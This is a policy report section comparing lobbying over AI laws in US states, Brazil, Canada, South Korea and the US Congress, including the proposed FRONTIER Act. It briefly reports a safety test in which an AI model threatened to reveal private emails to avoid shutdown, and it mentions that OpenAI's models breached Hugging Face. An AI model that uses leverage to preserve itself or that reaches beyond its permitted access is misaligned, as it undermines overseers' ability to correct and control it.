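| Generative AI systems | No special exemption | Exempt unless intended or advertised for profiling people in these decisions |

The Orange County Business Council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) objected that the bill still created a new California-specific compliance and liability framework. The bill died after failing to pass the Senate by the deadline.

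By then AB 1018 was quite similar to Colorado's replacement law, which passed easily. The two bills probably fared differently because of what would happen if legislators did nothing. In Colorado a much stricter law would have taken effect on 30 June, so companies had good reason to accept a lighter one. In California companies would have faced only the rules they already had. Those rules weren't trivial. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* describes two sets of 2025 regulations, one on automated decisions and the other on AI discrimination in employment. But companies would have to follow them whether or not AB 1018 passed.

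Unions did better with a bill about the workplace. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an early version of the "No Robo Bosses Act", objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. A narrower version, SB 947, passed in 2026. Under the bill, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, and if they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

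The state labour federation sponsored SB 947 and CalChamber led the opposition, citing "overly broad definitions", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Labour leaders had told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). That pressure can't fully explain why SB 947 passed and AB 1018 didn't, since a large union had sponsored AB 1018 too. SB 947 also had a narrower subject and put its duties on employers, which gave software vendors less reason to oppose it.

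### Connecticut

Connecticut's legislature failed to regulate business use of AI in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 bill, SB 2, would have set up a general framework for high-risk AI. It passed the Senate after a last-minute deal, but the House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. CT Mirror reports that he had long worried about the effect of regulation on business and innovation.

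The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes SB 5, the 2026 bill, as a set of more targeted obligations in place of a single framework. One part restricts sexual chatbots for minors. The part on employment requires companies to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions but does not require risk assessments. It doesn't mention "algorithmic discrimination," according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), three lawyers at Holland & Knight. The employment rules apply only to systems deployed from October 2027.

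The trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a committee hearing on 4 March. The Senate passed the bill 32–4 in April and the House 131–17 on 1 May. Some Republicans defended it, including David Rutigliano, who told the House that it was not "overbearing" and would not stifle innovation. On 7 May, CCIA's Kyle Sepe asked Governor Lamont for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed the bill later that month.

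CCIA opposed SB 5 even though legislators had already left out the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. SB 5 covers much else, so CCIA may not have objected to the hiring rules in particular. Still, OCBC opposed AB 1018 even after it was shortened, and most of the associations responded to SB 53 the same way. Governors were much more likely than trade associations to accept a bill once it had been cut back.

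### Why some vendors wanted impact assessments

Some companies that sell business software were more receptive to the idea behind these bills. BSA, their lobby group, published a framework in 2021 that recommended impact assessments for high-risk AI and gave developers and deployers different tasks. Workday, whose recruiting tools are the kind of product the bills targeted, publicly supported mandatory impact assessments in 2023 and 2024. These positions did not commit either organization to supporting every bill that required such assessments.

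Workday had a practical reason to support such laws. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant proceed with a discrimination case against the company, on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. A vendor could therefore face a lawsuit without any new AI law. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had completed the required paperwork, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Large vendors also tend to have compliance staff, and their biggest customers ask for such documents anyway.

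A start-up gets much less from that bargain. It has to pay for the assessment before it has many customers, and it is less likely to have been sued. This best explains the split between established vendors and the venture investors who attacked state laws. Microsoft and IBM also sell business software, so they share some of Workday's incentives, but that does not show how either company lobbied on a particular bill.

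### Who should answer for a biased tool?

Dividing the duties between developer and deployer is hard because each has only part of the information. In hiring, the vendor knows how it built the tool and what data it used, while the employer knows who applied and what cut-off score it set. A tool that treats men and women alike in the vendor's tests can still reject far more women at a company whose applicants are different or whose cut-off is higher.

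The July 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required the vendor to test a tool first and an auditor to later compare those results with what happened at a large deployer. If the auditor found unexpected bias, the vendor would have to tell its other customers and explain how to reduce it. A deployer that substantially modified a tool and used it on more than 6,000 people would take on the developer's duties. The scheme depended on outside audits, which cost money, and it disappeared when legislators removed them from the bill.

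Colorado's replacement law deals with harm mostly after it happens, in court. It bans contract clauses that shift fault to the other party, which protects small employers because a large vendor could otherwise require such a clause as a condition of sale. In this respect, the lighter law is fairly tough on vendors. The last version of AB 1018, by contrast, required vendors to do little except write instructions and left most of the remaining work to employers, so it isn't surprising that employers' groups kept fighting it.

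Colorado's new law and the last version of California's AB 1018 both favored AI model developers by exempting general-purpose models unless the developer intended or marketed them for the decisions covered. Google and OpenAI had asked the EU for a similar exemption in 2022.

### Lawsuits and notices

Companies worried about lawsuits even though AB 1018 gave individuals no general right to sue under it. Only public bodies, including the attorney general, local prosecutors and the Civil Rights Department, could enforce the July 2025 version, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a court had counted each applicant who was not notified as a separate violation, an employer that forgot to notify 100 people could have owed up to $2.5 million. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce most of SB 5, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

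The bigger risk came from existing law. AB 1018 also specified how compliance or noncompliance would count in cases under two California civil rights statutes that do let individuals sue. Companies also had reason to dislike compulsory testing because a company that finds a disparate impact in its tool has produced written evidence for anyone who sues it. Campaigners wanted testing because it produces that evidence, since applicants rejected by a biased tool usually can't find out that a tool was used or that it was biased.

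Companies objected to notifying individuals because employers use a great deal of software that scores or sorts people, and early versions of the bills would have required a detailed explanation almost every time they used it. Later amendments to AB 1018 largely addressed this objection. The last text allowed employers to give advance notice through a general statement on their website or an automatic reply.

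### Costs, existing law and the patchwork

Business groups said these laws would cost too much, especially for small firms, but they rarely estimated the cost. OCBC warned that uncertainty and possible liability would discourage small and mid-sized businesses from using AI, without estimating either. The worry was reasonable for the 2025 text because many mid-sized companies would have needed an audit. Its threshold was 6,000 people in three years, or 2,000 a year, which an employer reaches with 20 vacancies a year and 100 applicants for each. The argument was much weaker by August 2026, when the text no longer required audits but OCBC's position hadn't changed.

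Labour replied directly to the U.S. Chamber's argument that existing law should come first. In a statement published by the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2025), Tazamisha Alexander, a county benefits worker and SEIU board member, pointed out that California already has laws against discrimination by humans and argued that automated systems should be held to a standard too. The Chamber is right that discrimination is illegal whoever or whatever commits it, but anti-discrimination law depends on people noticing that something went wrong, and a notice or a bias test lets them do so. Supporters of AB 1018 added that state protections mattered more after the federal government retreated from regulating AI.

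CCIA, OCBC and the venture investors all complained about a patchwork of state laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden, because nobody has to comply with a bill that fails. The 131 that passed include laws on many subjects besides automated decisions. Of the four states discussed here, only Colorado has enacted a general law on automated decisions, and it hasn't taken effect yet.

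A vendor selling in several states does face different rules, however, partly because the associations succeeded in blocking similar bills. EPIC described AB 1018 as similar to Colorado's 2024 law, and IAPP noticed the same resemblance in Virginia's bill. Legislators were copying one another, which is how states usually end up with matching rules when Congress doesn't act. The associations opposed the copies as well as the original. That was consistent if they thought the rules were too burdensome even when every state shared them, but it means they objected mainly to the content of the laws and only secondarily to the differences between them. The laws that passed have less in common than the bills that failed. Colorado requires explanations and human review, Connecticut requires disclosure in employment, and California restricts how employers use software to fire people.

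## What did companies ask for in Brazil, Canada and South Korea?

While American states were drafting laws on automated decisions, Brazil, Canada and South Korea each wrote a national AI bill with risk tiers, like the EU's AI Act. All three bills also put duties on general-purpose models. Brazil's has passed one chamber of Congress, Canada's died in committee in January 2025, and South Korea's became law and took effect in January 2026.

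### Brazil's Bill 2338

*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that in 2021 and 2022 much of Brazil's private sector wanted a law of general principles with no risk tiers. Zanatta and Rielli are not neutral, since they work for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that helped draft Brazil's AI bill. But in December 2022 a committee of legal experts advised the Senate to regulate AI by risk, and in May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, put many of the committee's ideas into Bill 2338 (Martins, 2025, *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*).

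The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would ban AI systems of "excessive risk", including autonomous weapons, illegitimate scoring of citizens by the state, and software that predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. The next tier covers high-risk uses, such as hiring and firing, student admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, policing and border control.

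The CV-ranking tool described earlier would be high-risk in Brazil, as it is in the EU. Its vendor or the employer would have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human review. People would also have some rights whatever the level of risk, including the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system.

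Articles 29 to 33 of the bill require developers of general-purpose and generative AI to assess risks, keep documentation, publish summaries of their training data and cooperate with others in the supply chain. An early self-assessment of risk is compulsory for these systems but optional for most others, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. The bill defines "systemic risk" by a system's possible effects on fundamental rights, whereas the EU presumes it from training compute.

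The most unusual part concerns copyright. Academic and other public institutions may mine copyrighted works for AI research if they obtained the works legitimately, have no commercial purpose and do not unjustifiably harm the owners' interests. Otherwise, the owner can forbid it, and a company that trains on protected works has to pay for them. The EU's AI Act does not require payment.

### What industry asked the Senate for

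By 2024 the main business associations had stopped asking for a law without tiers and were arguing about what the tiers should contain. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which represents Brazilian manufacturers, wanted oversight to cover only the risks named in the law. Technology companies wanted the same, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024). President Lula's government wanted regulators to be able to add new uses as they appeared, although its industry ministry stressed the legal certainty that investors wanted.

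A closed list would tell companies in advance what they had to do. But Congress would have to pass another law whenever someone found a new harmful use, and Bill 2338 had already spent 19 months in one Senate committee. Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, kept the list open. The EU's list is also open, since the Commission can add uses to it.

ABES, the Brazilian software association, objected more broadly that the text was "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's law and concentrated on "regulating the technology, not the use made of it". It proposed limiting the law to high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models.

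The comparison with the EU is partly right. Martins cites an analysis of the November 2024 text by the think tank ITS Rio, which found that more than half of the text's 56 obligations applied equally to developers, distributors and the organisations using AI. Most of the EU's obligations fall on developers. But the rest of ABES's position seems inconsistent, because it accepted a category for general-purpose models, which are a technology with no particular use. Microsoft and BSA had tried to keep that category out of the EU's law in 2022. ABES's proposal would mainly have removed people's rights against ordinary, low-risk systems.

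| Request | Who made it | Senate text, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only the uses named in the law as high-risk | CNI and technology companies | Refused: regulators can add uses |
| Use existing sector regulators instead of one new authority | Businesses in several industries | Granted, with the data protection agency coordinating |
| Drop rules on mass layoffs and on workers' part in impact assessments | CNI | Granted |
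| Take recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list | Technology companies | Granted |
| Confine the law to high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models | ABES | Refused: some rights cover every system |
| No payment for training data and no duty to disclose it | ABES and 13 other associations | Refused |

CNI's clearest success was on employment. On 28 November 2024 Gomes published a version without several protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in writing impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli say he removed them at CNI's request. Those provisions would have cost a factory that installs AI much more than the company that built it, so CNI was lobbying as an employers' group. Senator Marcos Rogério then tried to delete the remaining provisions on workers and those on copyright, but Gomes refused.

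### Recommendation algorithms, Google and Meta

Gomes did accept another of Rogério's amendments, which took systems that curate, recommend and distribute online content off the high-risk list. YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X depend on such systems. If the systems had stayed on the list, they would have needed safeguards against discriminatory bias and more transparency about data. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, blamed the change on pressure from technology companies and far-right parties.

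This account is plausible, but the public record doesn't show who wrote the amendment. Opposition senators had their own reason to want it, since they feared that regulating recommendations would lead to censorship. The EU doesn't list recommendation algorithms as high-risk either, but a separate EU law on large platforms covers them. Brazil's nearest equivalent, the "Fake News" bill, had been shelved earlier in 2024.

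Google and Meta had fought that bill openly. Google put a warning about it on its Brazilian home page, and Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. Martins argues that the campaign damaged their reputations and that they therefore stayed quiet about the AI bill. Sympathetic senators and experts connected to organisations the companies funded made their arguments instead.

In March 2024 a delegation of Brazilian senators went to Washington and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as US officials and think tanks. Two of the senators then submitted dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some with identical wording. A government relations manager from Google's Brazilian arm also spoke at a Senate committee hearing that spring, according to the minutes (Senado Federal, 2024).

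Sources in the Senate told Núcleo, the Brazilian outlet whose investigation the Pulitzer Center published, that it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments. When Núcleo asked who had visited the Senate during the committee's last meetings, officials refused to say, on the grounds that the names were personal information under data protection law. It is fairly clear that Google and Meta lobbied for a weaker bill, but outsiders cannot match a particular clause to either company. Identical amendments show that the senators shared a source, which could have been a company, an association or one of the think tanks.

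### Objections from the other side

Idec, a consumer group, had the opposite complaint about the bill. In May 2024 it asked senators to list credit scoring as high-risk and to make everyone in the supply chain jointly liable for harm, without the victim having to prove fault (Idec, 2024). December's high-risk list did not name credit scoring, but it covered access to essential private services, which a regulator might read as including loans. Febraban, the banks' federation, supported the final text and praised its balance between protecting rights and encouraging innovation. The omission of credit scoring may be another reason for its support.

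Idec also objected to making the early risk assessment optional, saying this "drastically reduces" the safeguards because an authority would be less likely to find a problem before the system hurt someone. The objection is strong because a company that never assesses its system may not notice that it belongs in the high-risk tier, and the regulator would have no document to check. Idec added that each version of the bill removed more rights while large technology companies liked it more.

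Data Privacy Brasil disagreed with Idec about the result. It had protested publicly in November, when the worker protections were removed, but it backed the December text because that version kept the tiers, the rights and the open list. Fernandes, a critic, told Brasil de Fato that too many binding rules had become "good practices".

The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, after Gomes accepted 49 of almost 200 amendments in whole or in part. An earlier attempt to vote had failed, which Brasil de Fato attributed to lobbying by technology companies and CNI and to resistance from the right. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. By then Gomes had support from Febraban, private health companies, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and a coalition of digital rights groups. Most of the businesses supporting him use AI more than they build it, while ABES, which represents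 software companies, was still asking for changes.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025 and set up a special committee, which held 12 hearings between May and September. In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) found that the private sector made up 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and researchers 15%. At the hearing on Brazil's competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from companies and none from civil society. One unresolved question was whether to regulate foundation models or only the systems that people build with them. Someone compared models to engines and systems to cars, as California's business associations had done a year earlier.

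At a hearing on 16 September 2025, IBM's Jonathan Goudinho asked the committee to regulate the risk of a use, not the technology. According to the Chamber's summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, he gave the example of a company that rents out a language model to one customer for use in a shop and to another for medical diagnosis, where only the customers control the risk. Article 25 requires both developer and user to assess the impact of a high-risk system, but he wanted the developer to supply the information and the customer to write the assessment.

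IBM's position was more moderate than the "purpose neutral" argument Google made in Brussels, because IBM accepted that developers should carry some responsibility. The bill already partly addresses IBM's position, since the duty is supposed to vary with each company's role and one company can ask another for the information it needs.

Goudinho also said Articles 29 to 33 were disproportionate because they covered free and open models regardless of who made them or why, and he called the promised relief for these models too vague. IBM had signed the EU's Code of Practice only weeks before, but the two positions are compatible because the Code's duties are not identical to those in the Brazilian articles, and European law exempts some open-source developers from part of the paperwork. IBM also asked Brazil to presume that companies following international standards comply with the law, much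 as OpenAI had asked California to accept the European code.

Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, wanted much more. Its president, Marcos Ferrari, argued that AI that reroutes network traffic does not threaten fundamental rights and should not be classed as high-risk. He then proposed excluding the entire telecoms sector from the law, although his argument doesn't cover an operator using AI to screen job applicants or decide who gets a contract.

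Government departments asked for exceptions too. Like Idec, an official from the management ministry wanted the early risk assessment to be compulsory again. But he also suggested that AI used to decide on benefits should be high-risk only if it is highly autonomous. The state would be one of the largest users of such systems.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy writing the Chamber's version, agreed with IBM that the definitions were too elastic and that each company's responsibilities should be clearer. He also worried that strict rules on training data might leave Brazil only a consumer of AI. So the copyright payments look more vulnerable in the Chamber than they were in the Senate, though he didn't promise to remove them.

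The Chamber still hasn't voted on the main bill. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was unfinished and the Chamber needed an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. A companion government bill would set up the network of regulators. The main bill was still in the Chamber in early November, after the October national elections, when Caldero (2026) wrote in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that it still required developers to pay rights holders. It should outlast the current legislature, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that came from the Senate. If the deputies change the text, the Senate will have to consider it again.

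### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. Nearly all the Act's duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems, but the bill left the definition of that term to later regulations. Companies therefore knew the penalties, up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences, before they could tell which of their products the law would cover.

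In April 2023, more than 75 researchers and business people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, nevertheless urged Canada's Parliament to pass the bill. It was probably easier to agree on then because it didn't yet name any company's products.

That changed in autumn 2023, when the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee proposed amendments. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, decisions about access to services, biometrics, health care, policing, and the moderation and ranking of online content. They also set separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems and divided the remaining duties among the companies that build, sell and operate AI.

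Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified to the committee in February 2024. Google and Meta objected to treating the moderation and ranking of content as high-impact. Amazon and Microsoft thought the bill did too little to separate risky uses from harmless ones. Their criticism was reasonable, since a class covering employment could include both a program that schedules interviews and one that rejects applicants, two uses that the EU treats differently. The companies also wanted Canada's rules to match those of its trading partners, a natural request because Canada's market is small compared with that of the EU or the United States.

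Meta's and Google's objection is harder to assess. A platform's ranking algorithm affects far more people than any hiring tool, which is a good reason to regulate it. But it rarely makes a decision about one person that a reviewer could overturn, so rules designed for loan refusals fit it badly. That would be a better argument for writing separate rules for platforms than for leaving them out.

The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, before the committee had finished with it. The committee had spent months stuck on the privacy half of the package, especially a proposed tribunal, and the government had no majority, so industry lobbying was not the main reason the bill failed. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and wouldn't bring the act back in the same form.

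### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its broad part covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring, loans and public services. Companies that supply this AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, keep a human in charge and tell users about it in advance. The Act's narrow part covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that the South Korean government set by decree and that matches California's. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the science ministry.

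Few companies anywhere have trained a model that large, so the narrow part mattered little to most Korean firms. They worried about whether they were supplying high-impact AI. Startup Alliance, a support organisation, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the act took effect and found that only 2% had a compliance plan.

Korean industry groups asked for more time, and in April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party legislator, proposed suspending the act's duties for three years. The Assembly didn't adopt her proposal, but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for Google. Start-ups would probably worry more about the cost of compliance lawyers.

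American companies had less reason to complain about that arrangement. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised it as a reference case for other countries because it put guidance before punishment, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), a report for the news agency Newspim. The report also includes the argument that differing national rules discourage investment and that governments should build on international standards. AWS was praising how the government enforces the law, and may still dislike what the law requires.

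Industry's complaints about definitions outlasted its complaints about fines. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still questioning how to judge whether a system was high-impact, 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported in July. By then legislators had amended the act for other purposes, to encourage public bodies to consider AI products first and to help people who struggle to use AI. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the act for leaving it unclear which company owes which duty. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) adds a complaint from the public's side, that victims have no adequate procedure for seeking redress when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

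Companies can read a vague definition in their own favour while nobody is being fined, but the vagueness becomes more expensive once enforcement begins. The ministry can start imposing fines from 22 January 2027 unless it extends the grace period, so companies will probably push harder for clearer criteria or more time.

### Lists, models and dates

In all three countries, companies asked for a shorter or clearer list of high-risk uses. The most direct clash was over recommendation algorithms, which Brazil's senators and Canada's minister both put on their lists. Platform companies objected in both countries. Brazil's Senate removed the entry, and Canada's bill never became law.

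Fewer companies asked for general-purpose models to be exempt than in Brussels in 2022, when that was the main request. The EU had since put duties on models, and in Brazil ABES accepted regulation of them. Brazilian software firms that build on foreign laboratories' models can gain from such duties, as other vendors do. IBM, which makes its own models, asked only for lighter duties on open models and a fairer division of the compliance work.

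Requests for delay came mainly from companies in South Korea, the only one of the three countries with an enacted law and a start date. The EU was in the same position when 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause. Brazilian and Canadian companies were still trying to change the text of bills, and their legislatures moved slowly enough that the companies did not need to ask for more time.

In Brazil, companies and legislators disagreed most sharply over copyright, and the industry associations lost outright on that issue in the Senate. They were opposed by more than 600 artists and cultural organisations, including some of the country's best-known musicians, who wanted the copyright payments that companies were trying to avoid. The consumer groups that objected to changes in the high-risk list had no ally with that much money at stake.

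## What have companies sought from a single federal law?

The debates in Brazil, Canada and South Korea were each about the content of one national law. The United States has no comparable federal law for AI developers, and since 2025 its companies have argued at least as much about who may write the rules as about what the rules should say. They have asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. A federal law can set a ceiling, which overrides even stricter state laws, or a floor, which lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does.

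Fights in the states explain much of this shift. A trade association that helped defeat a bill in Virginia still had to fight a similar one in Connecticut, and an act of Congress could end all of these fights at once. Preemption is also easy for an association's members to agree on. Members that disagree about whether developers or deployers should carry a duty can still agree that they don't want fifty legislatures setting separate rules, though that agreement may end once someone drafts the federal law.

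### What OpenAI and others asked for in March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a body linking the federal government and private companies, to which developers could voluntarily submit models for review. In return, developers would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that companies "don't have to go through the state stuff".

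OpenAI told Scott Wiener to leave frontier safety to federal agencies. Seven months later, it asked the federal government to remove the state rules without replacing them with any mandatory federal rule.

Google also asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz wanted to stop states from regulating model development but leave them free to police harmful uses. Anthropic did not ask for preemption in its submission, which was mostly about security testing, export controls and electricity.

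*OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, predicted that the scope of preemption would be as contentious as the principle. Congress could displace state laws on how companies develop models, on what they build with them, or on both. OpenAI and Google had asked it to displace those on model development. Two months later the House of Representatives voted for a far broader measure.

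### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as discrimination law. The bill would have blocked Colorado's broad law and any narrow one like SB 53, and it set no federal requirements in their place.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was among the moratorium's supporters in the House, and Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate. That month, Sam Altman told a Senate committee he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium.

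Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times on 5 June that AI was changing too fast for such a long freeze, which would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he cited a safety test in which the company's latest model threatened to reveal private emails to prevent its own shutdown. Amodei proposed that Congress make developers publish how they test for such dangers, and he accepted that this federal standard could then supersede state laws. Anthropic's lobbying still annoyed the White House, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

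State officials objected to any loss of their powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. The legislators said it would cut off state experiments before anyone knew which policies worked.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had just collapsed, and Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

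### The executive order and the White House framework

In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were again circulating language to block enforcement. That attempt also failed, and on 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain leftover money from a federal broadband programme.

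Industry groups welcomed the order, while state attorneys general continued to oppose preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). EPIC, the privacy group that supported California's AB 1018, has contested each federal move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a governor may still not want to risk a federal lawsuit or a lost grant. The law firm Goodwin named the administration's campaign as one reason Colorado weakened its statute.

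The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA also wanted a single, light standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, praised the framework's urgency the same day, but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The Great American AI Act

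On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and licensed private bodies would have checked their work. Its revenue threshold was $500 million, the same as SB 53's (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces many of its safety provisions to the state laws it would have displaced.

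The Institute for Law & AI joked that the House draft bill was such a real compromise that "everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported preempting state laws with almost no federal rules in their place, accepted real federal duties, and Trahan accepted preemption. The institute advised against passing the draft because it thought the preemption too sweeping, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

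Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), a fair description of how it worked. Haworth was wrong to add that states would give up their protections "for nothing in return", because the draft offered audits and incident reports, whereas the 2025 moratorium had offered nothing.

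### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the two sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a developer's size.

| Tier | Which developers | Duties added at this tier |
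| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | All those covered | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, even from models used only internally |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue, and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

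A test based on AI spending is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. It can cover a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it sells much, which SB 53's revenue test might not cover.

The bill is much stricter than SB 53. Its fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if no one was hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' breach of Hugging Face.

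The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could ask for a fast hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Most of the industry had fought SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it required outside audits and set a legal standard for safety. The FRONTIER Act includes versions of both, though it doesn't create new liability for catastrophes.

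In exchange, Section 9(b) of the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the provision targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois law that also requires independent checks. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, enforce general laws and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

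### Who supports the bill

Five days after the bill's introduction, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which quoted praise from nine organisations, mostly think tanks and AI safety groups. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Some supporters have a stake in the bill. Fathom, for example, promotes independent verification of AI, and the bill would create a market for it.

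The sponsors' July list included no AI developers or technology trade associations, so OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and CCIA were all absent. In September Trahan's office said unnamed "industry stakeholders" had endorsed the bill (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). A company's absence from the list does not mean it opposes the bill, and the best evidence of Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's positions is still their support for preemption in 2025.

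TechNet, an association of technology executives, did not endorse the FRONTIER Act. It had called the June draft "a constructive starting point", but said of the new bill only that it welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". The new bill had less preemption and stronger auditing, which may explain why TechNet praised it less.

OpenAI has moved further than the associations. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published a week before the FRONTIER Act appeared, Lehane (2026) called the two sponsors' earlier draft a productive step with many provisions "worthy of support". He asked for clear requirements on the most capable systems, including independent audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. This was a major change from the voluntary review OpenAI proposed in March 2025.

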